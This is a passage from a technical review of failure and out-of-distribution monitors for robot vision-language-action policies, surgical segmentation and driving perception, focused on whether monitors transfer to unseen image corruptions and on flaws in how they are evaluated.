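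As a baseline, Mahato and Ren jittered each image slightly several times and measured how much the policy's actions varied. This score had an AUROC of 0.496 on occlusion, but it may be a weak version of a perturbation-based score. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) perturbs the policy itself instead of the image, and reports an AUROC of 0.958 for OpenVLA-OFT, a related policy, at the best perturbation strength. Even allowing for that choice of strength and the differences between the two tests, the gap is large enough that beating the image-jitter baseline proves little.

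None of the 100 colour-shift episodes failed, although 43 of the 100 clean episodes did. Both conditions used the same tasks and starting states, so a harmless colour change should have left roughly 43 failures. If each episode had a 43% chance of failing, 100 successes in a row would be practically impossible. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the discrepancy.

The colour change might have helped the policy, but a rise from 57% to 100% would be a notable finding, and Mahato and Ren don't claim it. An error in the setup or the logging seems at least as likely. Lighting can affect OpenVLA's performance. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a spotlight optimised to disrupt the policy cut its success on another set of LIBERO tasks from 84.0% to 1.6%. The unexplained colour-shift count is a reason for some caution about Mahato and Ren's other counts too.

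### Warnings on clean runs

Mahato and Ren also turned the scores into warnings. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps, and was followed by a five-step pause. On clean runs, the layer-16 logistic probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode, the fewest of any monitor at any layer. The mean-difference direction at layer 10 gave the most, 6.05.

These warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. The two figures imply episodes of about 380 steps. The threshold is set at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 19 steps in such an episode should exceed it, and a few warnings per episode are unsurprising. A false-alarm rate that looks low per step can be far too high for a robot that takes hundreds of steps per task.

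The figure of 3.32 may include correct warnings as well as false alarms, because "clean" describes only the images and many clean episodes failed. The threshold also came from the same runs, so new clean runs could produce more warnings. The robot performed a dummy action during each warning, which changed what happened next.

With the same response under occlusion, the probe gave 10.02 warnings per episode, with an average lead time of 182 steps before the logged failure, far outside the 15-step window on which it had looked very accurate. Either these early warnings were mostly false, or problems began long before the logged failure time.

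### How much of the fall comes from the corruption?

The occluded test episodes reused the tasks, starting states and random seed of the fitting episodes. The seed also determined the position of the black rectangle, so a second run could recreate an episode almost exactly. The AUROC of 0.972 is therefore closer to a score on the fitting data than to one on new episodes.

Under camera jitter, the robot started from the same states but received different images and moved differently, so the fall in the probe's score from 0.972 to 0.689 reflects both a new corruption and new trajectories. Testing the probe on occluded episodes with new starting states would separate the two effects. If it scored 0.75 there, the new trajectories would account for most of the fall.

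Some results in the appendix suggest that the trajectories matter a good deal. The probe's AUROC under occlusion was 0.815 when the robot performed a dummy action during each warning, and 0.740 when it repeated its last action instead. Only the robot's behaviour had changed from before, not the corruption. These responses themselves disturb the robot, so they are a poor substitute for new episodes, but they bring the occlusion score much closer to the jitter score.

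It is also unclear how well a monitor could do on jitter, because Mahato and Ren did not fit one on jittered images for comparison. They used only one seed and give no confidence intervals. Results for robot policies can vary a lot between seeds. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), the policy π0.5 failed all 25 attempts at one LIBERO-10 task over one range of seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 attempts over the two neighbouring ranges.

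The failure times are another weak point, because simple rules set them and nobody checked them by hand. For example, the rule for stalled progress fires when the robot has moved less than 0.015 simulator units closer to its target over 25 steps. The 15-step window before that moment lies entirely within the stall, so a monitor that gives high scores there is detecting a problem that has already begun. The software also deletes logged mistakes from episodes that later succeed, so an episode in which the robot drops an object, picks it up again and succeeds contributes only negatives.

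Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter timing criterion in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They annotated failure times in 3,180 episodes and count a failure as detected early only if the alarm comes no later than the annotated time. They found that a monitor detects failures earlier when it is fitted only on steps up to the failure, because with later steps included, it learns what a failed attempt looks like. They tested the monitor on new tasks but not on new corruptions.

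The difference between the 20-step window for fitting and the 15-step window for testing is probably a minor problem. Mahato and Ren note that they could refit the probe from the stored activations without running the robot again.

### Three explanations for the partial transfer

The hopeful explanation for the 0.689 is that the probe detects something in the policy's internal state, such as a sign of a grasp going wrong, that precedes failure whatever the cause. Mahato and Ren point out that the transfer is evidence against the probe detecting only black rectangles, but they don't rule out that it relies on a general image-quality cue or a task-progress cue.

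Occlusion and jitter both put black pixels in the image, and both can hide what the robot needs to see. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot policies, suggests that shifted images do harm by moving relevant parts of the scene out of view. A probe fitted on occlusion might therefore respond to jitter simply because the damage is similar.

However, a cue of this kind can't easily explain the 0.689. The test compares steps within failed jitter episodes, where every image is jittered. A score that detected only the presence of damage would be about equally high before the window and inside it, giving an AUROC near 0.5. To do better, it would have to detect damage that gets worse, or matters more, just before the failure, such as a shift that pushes the target out of view as the gripper closes. A score that did this would already be a useful warning of failure.

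Task progress is harder to rule out. When the logged failure time is the time limit, the positives are the last steps of the episode, so a score that rises with elapsed time would rank them perfectly. The appendix gives some evidence that the logged failures came late. In one set of occluded runs, warnings came an average of 444 steps before failure, so the failures in the episodes with warnings came, on average, at step 444 or later. A probe could probably also read task progress from the policy, since *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that linear probes could read task-relevant information from every robot policy it tested.

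With successful episodes included, Mahato and Ren also report an AUROC on jitter of 0.725 for the probe and 0.731 for the direction, both higher than on failed episodes alone. The increase is inconclusive because successful episodes may stop when the task is done. They would then add mostly early steps to the negatives, which would also raise the AUROC of a score based on elapsed time.

A simple check would use the step number as the score. If that gave an AUROC of about 0.69 on jitter, the step number would be enough to explain the probe's result. A stricter check would compare failed and successful episodes of the same task at the same step. The stored data should be enough for both. Until someone runs these checks, the transfer result is weak evidence for a general failure signal.

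### Two larger studies that don't isolate an unseen type

An image-quality cue is a bigger problem when a test mixes corruptions with different failure rates. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, provide a measure of how much this cue can contribute. Their model predicts failure from a camera image and the robot's instruction, and estimates how much removing each corruption would lower the risk. It represents the scene separately from the corruptions, with a block of numbers for each type of corruption. To estimate the effect of removing fog, it sets the fog block to zero and recalculates the risk.

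OpenVLA and π0.5 each ran for 2,500 simulated episodes, which covered six corruptions (lighting, table appearance, camera view, an added object, blur and fog), alone and in combination. OpenVLA's failure rate ranged from 39% with a changed table appearance to 96% with a changed camera view. On corrupted episodes, the failure-prediction model had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 for OpenVLA, depending on how far the episode had progressed. But a lookup table based only on which corruptions were present, and how often each combination led to failure, reached 0.862. On clean episodes, where the lookup table is useless, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, with large differences between training runs.

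Most of the model's skill on corrupted episodes could therefore come from recognising the corruption. All six types were in the training data, so the study does not test whether any of that skill would carry over to an unseen type. Sobolewski and colleagues also tested the model on five fog strengths it had not seen, and its estimate of fog's effect changed with the strength. They withheld whole types in a separate test, but it measured whether image features could reveal an unfamiliar corruption (AUROC 0.88), not whether the policy would fail.

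*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unseen types of change, but it reports only combined results for seen and unseen types. The researchers started from SAFE, an earlier monitor that reads a policy's internal activations, and expanded its fitting and calibration data with episodes that had extra objects in the scene and episodes that had reworded instructions. They then tested the monitor on 2,406 episodes per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that also changes conditions such as lighting and camera view. Some of these changes were absent from the fitting data.

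On that pool, the added episodes raised the study's ranking metric from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA and from 0.33 to 0.45 for another policy, π0. Only the π0 gain passed the study's corrected significance test. The metric covers only part of the usual curve, so a value below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than chance, and its values can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

The study also reports F1, which combines precision and recall. OpenVLA failed in 71% of the test episodes, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.83. SAFE scored 0.86 and SAFECAST 0.87. On a physical robot running π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and the SAFECAST variants scored 0.45 to 0.58, all below the 0.73 that a constant alarm would score.

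In an appendix, Rajaprakash and colleagues fit the monitor on other data, including three lighting changes and three table surfaces. Fitting on all three lighting changes worked at least as well as fitting on any one of them, and the same was true of the surfaces. But pooling all the additional changes usually worked less well than using the original extra objects and reworded instructions, except on π0's ranking metric. They warn that the monitor may still do worse on changes outside its fitting data.

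### An earlier warning from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen image classifiers transfer poorly between corruptions. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained the same type of network from scratch on one distortion at a time, then tested each network on the others. The networks sorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair.

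Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. The clearest failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

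Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, one on every distortion except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. The networks were 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out of their training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Recent results for robot policies are also uneven. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), tuning the vision part of OpenVLA-OFT raised its success rate under sensor noise from 72.8% to 92.6%, but left it at 55.2% when the camera view changed.

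A failure monitor may transfer better than these classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues trained whole networks on distorted images, so every feature could adapt to one kind of damage. The OpenVLA probe reads features that the policy had already learned, and fitting it on occlusion changes only how it weights them. If some of those features indicate a failing grasp under any corruption, the probe can use them under a new one. But it can just as easily rely on features that correlate with failure only under occlusion.

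## Does fitting on several corruptions prepare a monitor for one left out?

In the surgical video study by Pham and colleagues, fitting a monitor on five corruptions prepared it for a sixth almost as well as fitting it on all six. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on the left-out corruptions, compared with 0.827 when the fitting data included every corruption. But the test used only synthetic corruptions and three surgical sequences. The alarms were also much less usable than these scores suggest.

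### The surgical experiment

Pham and colleagues' TCSR-Monitor checks the instrument outlines that a frozen network draws. The researchers took ten sequences from the public EndoVis 2017 dataset, using seven (2,025 frames) for fitting and calibration and three (825 frames) for testing. They applied six corruptions at five severities to each test frame, producing 24,750 corrupted frames.

The monitor computes its 22 features from only the image and the network's output, so it needs no access to the network's hidden layers. The confidence features include the average probability inside the predicted instrument and the share of pixels where the network's prediction is highly uncertain. The shape features include the number of disconnected pieces and the length of the outline. The temporal features measure how much the outline overlaps the previous one and how far its centre has moved. The image-quality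 features measure brightness, contrast, sharpness and glare. The share of the frame covered by the predicted instrument is counted twice in the 22, once as a confidence feature and once as a shape feature.

The program that builds the decision trees, XGBoost, adds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The main baseline is entropy, which needs no fitting. For a pixel that the network assigns to an instrument with probability *p*, entropy is

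*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 0.5. A frame with high entropy is one where the network is unsure.

| Fitting data for TCSR-Monitor | Test data | TCSR-Monitor: AUROC | Entropy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames only | All six types | 0.753 | 0.465 |
| Five types | The sixth, averaged over six rounds | 0.814 | 0.481 |
| Severities 1 to 3 | Severities 4 and 5 | 0.831 | 0.408 |
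| All six types | All six types | 0.827 | 0.465 |

Fitting on five corruption types closed about four-fifths of the gap between the clean-only monitor and the one fitted on everything. Some of that gain may come from having more failures to fit on rather than from the variety of corruptions, since the network makes few mistakes on clean frames.

The remaining gap of 0.013 is too small to interpret. Entropy has no fitted parameters, so its AUROC on the same damaged frames should not depend on how the monitor was fitted, yet it is 0.481 in one row and 0.465 in two others. This difference of 0.016 is larger than the gap, and probably arose because Pham and colleagues averaged over corruption types in one case and over severities in the others.

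### Results for each left-out type

| Left-out corruption | TCSR-Monitor: AUROC | Entropy: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.811 | 0.319 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.806 | 0.455 |
| Brightness | 0.801 | 0.331 |
| Motion blur | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| JPEG compression | 0.773 | 0.444 |

The monitor's performance did not collapse on any corruption type, which is the best evidence in the study that it learned more than the appearance of particular corruptions. It also beat entropy on all six types, but entropy was a weak baseline. Under brightness changes and noise, entropy tended to be lower when the network was wrong than when it was right, so reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.68.

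A classifier fitted on the confidence features alone is a better comparison, and Pham and colleagues report that the full set of features improved on it only modestly in the leave-one-corruption-out test. For the monitor used in the clean test, they also measured how much each feature helped the trees separate failures from correct outlines. Confidence features accounted for 57.9% of the total, image quality for 20.6%, shape for 16.5% and change over time for 5.0%. The average probability inside the predicted instrument alone accounted for 36.0%. So most of the useful information was in the network's confidence, but raw entropy captured it poorly. The choice of classifier mattered less, since a random forest, which averages many independent trees, did at least as well as XGBoost.

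These results come from only three test sequences. On clean frames, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.877 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.99) for the looser definition of failure, an overlap below 0.5, and 0.793 (0.69 to 0.99) for the stricter one, an overlap below 0.75. The intervals come from resampling whole sequences and are crude, because drawing three sequences from three with replacement gives only ten different combinations, one of which contains no failures under the looser definition. The 24,750 corrupted frames are altered copies of the same 825 images, so they add conditions but no new operations. The main text gives no intervals for the leave-one-corruption-out results.

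On clean frames, entropy also had the better AUPRC under the looser definition, at 0.635 against 0.468. Only 14 frames failed by that definition.

Pham and colleagues tried to test the monitor on a second surgical dataset, CholecSeg8k, but every frame came out as a failure. They traced this to their own software, which looked for the wrong instrument labels and so compared nearly every prediction with an empty outline. They left a corrected run for later, so the monitor has not been properly tested on another hospital's video.

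### Is it detecting failure or damage?

A monitor fitted on damaged frames could do well just by recognising damage. To rule this out, Pham and colleagues ran what they call a circularity control, which tested whether the monitor's score separated failed outlines from correct ones among damaged frames only. The AUROC was 0.946, against 0.594 for entropy.

The control removes the difference between clean and damaged frames but leaves the difference between lightly and heavily damaged ones. At each severity, from mildest to strongest, the monitor's AUROC was 0.807, 0.822, 0.827, 0.861 and 0.825, all well below the pooled 0.946.

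When a failure and a correct outline have the same severity, the score orders them correctly with probability 0.807 to 0.861, depending on the severity. The pooled figure is 0.946, so the probability for pairs at different severities must be higher than that. If a fifth of all pairs had matching severities, for example, the rest would have to average about 0.975. A score can order most pairs at different severities correctly just by measuring how damaged each frame is. The average within a severity is 0.828, so holding severity fixed removes about a quarter of the pooled performance above chance.

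The 0.828 is much better evidence of failure detection than the 0.946, though it may still be slightly too high. Each severity mixes six corruption types, and some types cause more failures than others, so a monitor could raise its score by recognising the type. Testing within each combination of type and severity would rule out gains from recognising either. The main text reports how often the monitor beats entropy in those 30 combinations (26 times with the type left out of fitting) but gives no AUROC for them. It also does not name the monitor used in the circularity control. The averages match those of the monitor fitted on all six types, so the control probably does not involve an unseen corruption.

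The same weakness appears in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), in which AI coding agents trained estimators of the quality of medical outlines. Across all validation outlines, the estimators' scores correlated with true quality at 0.66 to 0.88 (rank correlation), but among competing outlines of the same case, the correlation fell to 0.25. The estimators had learned which cases were hard, which didn't help much in choosing between outlines of the same case. Agents using them rescued 11 of 38 failed outlines, compared with 10 for agents without them and 36 for agents given the true quality score.

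### Misses and false alarms

Pham and colleagues set one alarm threshold for all damaged frames so that the monitor would miss 10% of failures. It met that target overall, but missed half of the failures at the mildest severity.

| Severity | Failures missed, one threshold | Failures missed, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
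| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The overall rate doesn't show this because few failures happen at severity 1 (at most about 11%, given the other rows). But a monitor may be most useful for these failures, since a surgeon can already see that a badly blurred picture is unreliable.

Mondrian calibration fixes the imbalance by setting a separate threshold for each severity, so that no group exceeds the 10% target on the calibration data. This lowers the threshold for mild damage, so many correct outlines are flagged too. The false-alarm rate rose from 12.8% to 58.7% at severity 1, and from 17.6% to 34.2% over all damaged frames.

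Using a single threshold for everything also causes false alarms. At the threshold used in the circularity control, the monitor raised alarms on 8.0% of correct outlines at severity 1, 40.4% at severity 3 and 8.9% at severity 5. (The 8.0% differs from the 12.8% above, probably because the thresholds differ.) Pham and colleagues attribute the fall at severity 5 to failures becoming common, but that alone would not change a rate calculated over correct outlines. The fall seems more likely to occur because the outlines still correct at severity 5 come from corruptions that barely affect the network. Pham and colleagues accept that alarms on two in five correct frames would make the monitor unusable in an operating theatre, and say that frame-level alarms would first need to be grouped into events or filtered in some other way.

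Using separate thresholds also requires knowing how severely each frame is corrupted. The researchers knew this because they had applied the corruption themselves, but a deployed system would have to estimate it from the image. On *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of corrupted driving images, the baseline model tracked severity well for underexposure (a correlation of 0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but hardly at all for defocus blur (0.12), JPEG compression (0.09) or sensor noise (−0.16). Noise and JPEG compression are two of the six corruptions in the surgical test. A wrong estimate would select the wrong threshold, and the miss rate could then be far from its target.

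### Moving the monitor to another network

Pham and colleagues also ran the monitor unchanged on outlines produced by SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model that was not trained on their surgical data. They gave SAM2 a box around each instrument, taken from the correct answers. Even so, 51.2% of its outlines failed the stricter definition, compared with 6.9% of the original network's.

The transferred monitor had an AUROC of 0.930 under that definition, but entropy reached 0.988 without any fitting. Under the looser definition, the figures were 0.896 and 0.984. SAM2 tends to be unsure when it is wrong, but the original network often isn't, so a monitor fitted on the original network's confident mistakes is a poor substitute for measuring SAM2's uncertainty directly.

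A monitor fitted on SAM2's own failures scored 0.997. Pham and colleagues divide the transferred monitor's score of 0.930 by 0.997 and say it recovers 93.3% of the possible performance. That ratio overstates how well the monitor transfers, because a random score would recover 50% by the same calculation. Counting only the improvement over chance, the transferred monitor recovers about 87%.

### Leaving out a type of robot error

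Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran a leave-one-type-out test on robot world models, networks that predict what will happen if a robot carries out a given series of actions. The test changes the robot's actions rather than its camera images, so it does not use corruptions in the sense meant here. The world model itself, rather than a separate monitor, rates how likely the actions are to succeed. But the test raises the same question of whether examples of some causes of failure help with one left out.

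The released model did no better than chance at separating good actions from bad, with an AUROC of 0.497 on the main set of tasks. Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations in six ways, such as gripping too weakly or tilting the wrist. They ran every altered version in a simulator to see whether it still succeeded, then continued training the model on 242 failures and 580 successes. The AUROC rose to 0.743 on altered demonstrations held out of this training. Within groups that shared the same type and severity of alteration, it averaged 0.714, up from 0.537. Most of the improvement therefore remained under this stricter check, which the surgical study lacks.

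Xu and colleagues then removed one type of error at a time and trained two models without it. The table shows how many failures of the removed type each model rated as successes. The counts combine two groups of test failures that the paper reports separately as percentages.

| Error type left out | Failures tested | Rated as success: released model | Rated as success: first new model | Rated as success: second new model |
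|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 56 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Premature release | 67 | 48 | 22 | 27 |
| Contact oscillation | 32 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrist tilt | 57 | 39 | 41 | 41 |
| Carry slip | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Training on other errors roughly halved the monitor's mistakes on insufficient grip and premature release but did not reduce them on wrist tilt. The improvement on contact oscillation came entirely from one group of 13 failures. Carry slip had too few failures to support a conclusion, and approach overshoot was not tested.

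Even the good results need care because this test includes only failures, so a model that rated everything lower would also appear to improve. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model rated fewer training failures as successes, but its average rating for successful actions fell to 0.147, below the dividing line of 0.5. In the model trained on all six types, the share of successful wrist-tilt runs wrongly rated as failures nearly doubled, from 35.0% to 68.4%. Repeating the leave-one-out test with successes included would show how much of the model's ability to tell successes from failures carries over to the type left out.

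### What makes a left-out type easy

Similarity between types may explain the robot results. Gripping too weakly and letting go too early both end with the gripper losing the object, so when one is left out, the training data still includes a similar type. None of the other types is similar to wrist tilt. Five types are too few to test this explanation, but image classifiers provide better evidence.

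The distance that Mintun and colleagues found to predict most classifier errors has a simple form. If φ(*x*) stands for a network's internal features for image *x*, the shift that alteration *t* causes is

*f*(*t*) = average of φ(*t*(*x*)) − φ(*x*) over a sample of images.

The distance from the training set *A* to a new corruption *c* is then

*d* = the smallest value of ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*c*)‖ over all *a* in *A*,

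where *f*(*c*) is itself an average over many random versions of *c*.

They use the nearest training alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough to keep error low. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero. Adding many dissimilar alterations also did little harm as long as a similar one was present. Both results favour fitting on a wide range of corruptions, since each added corruption is another chance to include one similar to an unseen corruption.

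The benefit shrinks when no corruption in the range is close to the one left out. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, while matching the overall difficulty for an ordinary classifier. Classifiers trained with each of seven robustness methods made more errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The best of these, trained with a combination of two methods, had an error rate of 41.0% on ImageNet-C and 48.3% on the new set, still below the ordinary classifier's 57.7%. But its gains were very uneven, with 31 points fewer errors on one striped kind of noise and about 2 points fewer on a pattern called inverse sparkles.

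Training on a mixture of noises has the same limit. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) found that training on several kinds of noise made classifiers much more robust than training on any single kind. But classifiers had good protection against noise that changes a limited number of pixels by any amount only if they were trained on that noise. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' finding on salt-and-pepper noise.

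A corruption's name is a poor guide to which other corruptions it resembles. Mintun and colleagues noticed that frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles pixels. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes measuring overlap directly by training one classifier on each of two corruptions and testing how far each classifier's robustness carries over to the other corruption. The score is 1 if the two corruptions overlap completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), notes that noise and blur overlap because both damage fine detail.

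This may be relevant to an odd result in the surgical study. Gaussian noise was the only noise among the six types, while motion blur was one of two blurs, so the monitor should have scored lower on noise when each was left out. Instead it scored 0.811 on noise and 0.779 on motion blur. Perhaps fitting on the two blurs prepared it for noise. It is equally possible that failures under noise are easier for any monitor to detect. This seems to be true of failures under contrast, where the monitor scored high and entropy also did well without any fitting. Fitting and testing a monitor on each type separately would show which explanation is right, but the main text doesn't report this.

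Which corruptions count as similar may also differ between a classifier and a monitor. TCSR-Monitor measures sharpness by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Blur lowers this measure and noise raises it, so trees fitted to associate low sharpness with failure would rate a noisy frame as especially good. The monitor must have relied on other features to reach 0.811. *Vmem-φ* (2026), which studies a detector for cameras that record changes in brightness, found that quite different corruptions can change a detector's features in similar ways, and that similar corruptions can change them in different ways. It therefore makes sense to calculate distances in the features the monitor uses.

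How much of the system adapts to the corruption probably matters too. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (Rezaei and Norouzzadeh, 2023) left a classifier's weights unchanged and adjusted only the averages and variances used to rescale its features. Values taken from one corruption often reduced accuracy on others, but they carried over well between different kinds of noise. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch did not generalize well even from one kind of noise to another.

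None of these distances can be calculated for a corruption nobody has thought of. One alternative is to predict how much performance the monitor will lose from its behaviour on known data. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) tried this for detectors of faults in radio signals, using a simple statistical model to predict how much a detector's AUROC would fall under changed conditions. The model explained 46% of the variation in that fall for a class of fault excluded from its training data. But there were only four classes, and one of the predictors was the original AUROC, which is also used to calculate the fall. The method has not been shown to work for cameras.

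Testing whether similarity predicts a monitor's success would take many more than six corruptions. Research on image quality already uses more, and *Image Quality Assessment* (2026) leaves out each of 24 distortion types in turn. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruption types as a dataset and setting aside dissimilar types for tuning and the final test. Splitting six types evenly would leave only two each for fitting, tuning and testing.

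## Do monitors fitted only on clean data avoid the problem?

Fitting a monitor only on clean data partly avoids the problem. The monitor can't learn to recognise a particular corruption instead of failure, but it still relies on some measurement of the image. It will miss corruptions that barely change that measurement and raise false alarms on harmless changes that alter it a lot. Developers also often choose the monitor's settings using degraded or unusual images, so the test conditions are less new than they appear.

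### How the scores work

The simplest score needs no fitting beyond that of the base model. A classifier computes a raw output *f*(*i*) for each class *i*, and the softmax function turns these outputs into numbers that add up to 1:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*f*(*i*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*f*(*j*)/*T*), summed over all classes *j*.

The temperature *T* is normally 1. The largest *p*(*i*) is the model's confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when this confidence is low. Entropy, the baseline in the surgical study, is −Σ *p*(*i*) log *p*(*i*) for several classes.

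Both scores fail when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong label. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, attribute this to the exponential function, which turns a modest lead in the raw outputs into near certainty. If the outputs for car, truck and cyclist are 5, 1 and 0, the confidence in "car" is 98%. In their example, a network whose only classes are road users may label a deer as a car with high confidence.

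Distance scores compare the network's internal features with those of clean images. To fit the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for each class. For a new image with features *z*, the monitor looks up μ and Σ for the predicted class and computes

*d* = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)).

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature varies by about 1 unit among clean images of cars and another, independent of it, by about 10. An image 5 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 5, while an image 5 units from the mean on the second has a distance of 0.5. Nitsch and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, which ignores this spread and compares only the directions of *z* and μ. It was among the best-performing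 scores in all their tests, though their unfamiliar images showed new objects, not corruptions.

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clean data. It stores the features *z*(1), …, *z*(*n*) of the clean images and finds the most similar one:

score = 1 − max cos(*z*, *z*(*i*)).

An image far from every stored example gets a high score, even if it is close to their average. However, the monitor has to store and search the examples' features.

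Reconstruction error, the score that autoencoders provide, works on the image itself. If *E* is the compressing step and *D* the rebuilding step, the score of an image *x* is

‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖².

Noise is hard to compress, so it should raise this score, but blur removes detail and may lower the score by making the image easier to reconstruct. Nitsch and colleagues also note that such methods add computation at runtime.

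Density models estimate how common a set of features is among clean images. A Gaussian mixture model describes the clean features as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

*p*(*z*) = Σ π(*k*) *N*(*z*; μ(*k*), Σ(*k*)),

where π(*k*) is the share of the data in cloud *k*. The score is −log *p*(*z*), so rare features score high. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It learns a reversible function *g* that maps the clean features onto a single standard bell-shaped cloud, and then calculates

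log *p*(*z*) = log *N*(*g*(*z*); 0, *I*) + log |det *J*(*z*)|.

Here *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *z*. To keep this term easy to compute, each layer of a common type of flow leaves half the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half.

A density model is only as informative as the features it describes, so recent work often takes features from a frozen vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Fitting the monitor then means fitting only the density model.

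### Settings chosen with outliers

An early detector called ODIN shows how outliers can enter a method that never trains on them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, started from softmax confidence and made two changes. They raised the temperature, up to 1,000 in some cases. They also moved every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's confidence:

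*x*′ = *x* − ε sign(−∇ log *S*(*x*)),

where *S* is the confidence and ∇ its gradient with respect to the pixels. Familiar images tend to gain more confidence from this step than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

In one test, the share of outliers that passed as normal fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. But Liang and colleagues chose the best combination of 10 values of *T* and 21 of ε separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. The detector was therefore tuned to each kind of outlier in the test, even though the network never trained on outliers. They report in an appendix that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed unimportant. That may hold for their datasets, but Shafaei and colleagues found in their three-dataset evaluation that tests that reuse the same outliers can be misleading.

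According to Nitsch and colleagues, the version of the Mahalanobis detector they built on also needed a set of outliers during development, so they left it out of their comparison. They instead trained their classifier to be unsure about artificial outliers generated by a second network. One of their metrics still assumes the best possible threshold for the test outliers, which a deployed monitor would not have.

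*Generalized ODIN* (2020) removed the need for outliers in choosing ε. It picks the value that gives clean validation images the highest score, so it can use the same value for every test. Several recent methods also set their parameters using only clean data. For example, some robot monitors calibrate their scores on successful attempts, and engineers can choose the number of components in a Gaussian mixture with a criterion that balances fit against complexity on the clean features.

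Even when monitors are fitted only on clean data, information about the corruptions often leaks in through tuning. A paper may compare a dozen encoders and several density models on fog and rain, then recommend the best pair, even though none of the monitors was fitted on foggy images.

### Foundation models as monitors for driving

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They fitted their monitors on the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and used its validation images as the clean part of the test. The rest included street scenes with unfamiliar objects, images with synthetic fog, rain or lens flare, and real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

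The features came from four families of foundation models: CLIP, trained to match images with text; DINO and DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and Grounding DINO, trained to find objects named in a text. The five scores fitted on these features were two based on average cosine similarity, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around most of the clean data), a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

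The table shows the share of degraded images that each monitor missed when its threshold was set so that 5% of clean images raise an alarm. All four monitors use a normalizing flow, and each column shows one of the two best versions of that encoder.

| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
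| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

Grounding DINO did best on most conditions, but it missed about a third of the images with light fog or real rain. Keser and colleagues suggest that synthetic rain was easier to detect because the synthetic images have drops on the lens, whereas the real ones show only wet streets and falling rain, which change the image less abruptly.

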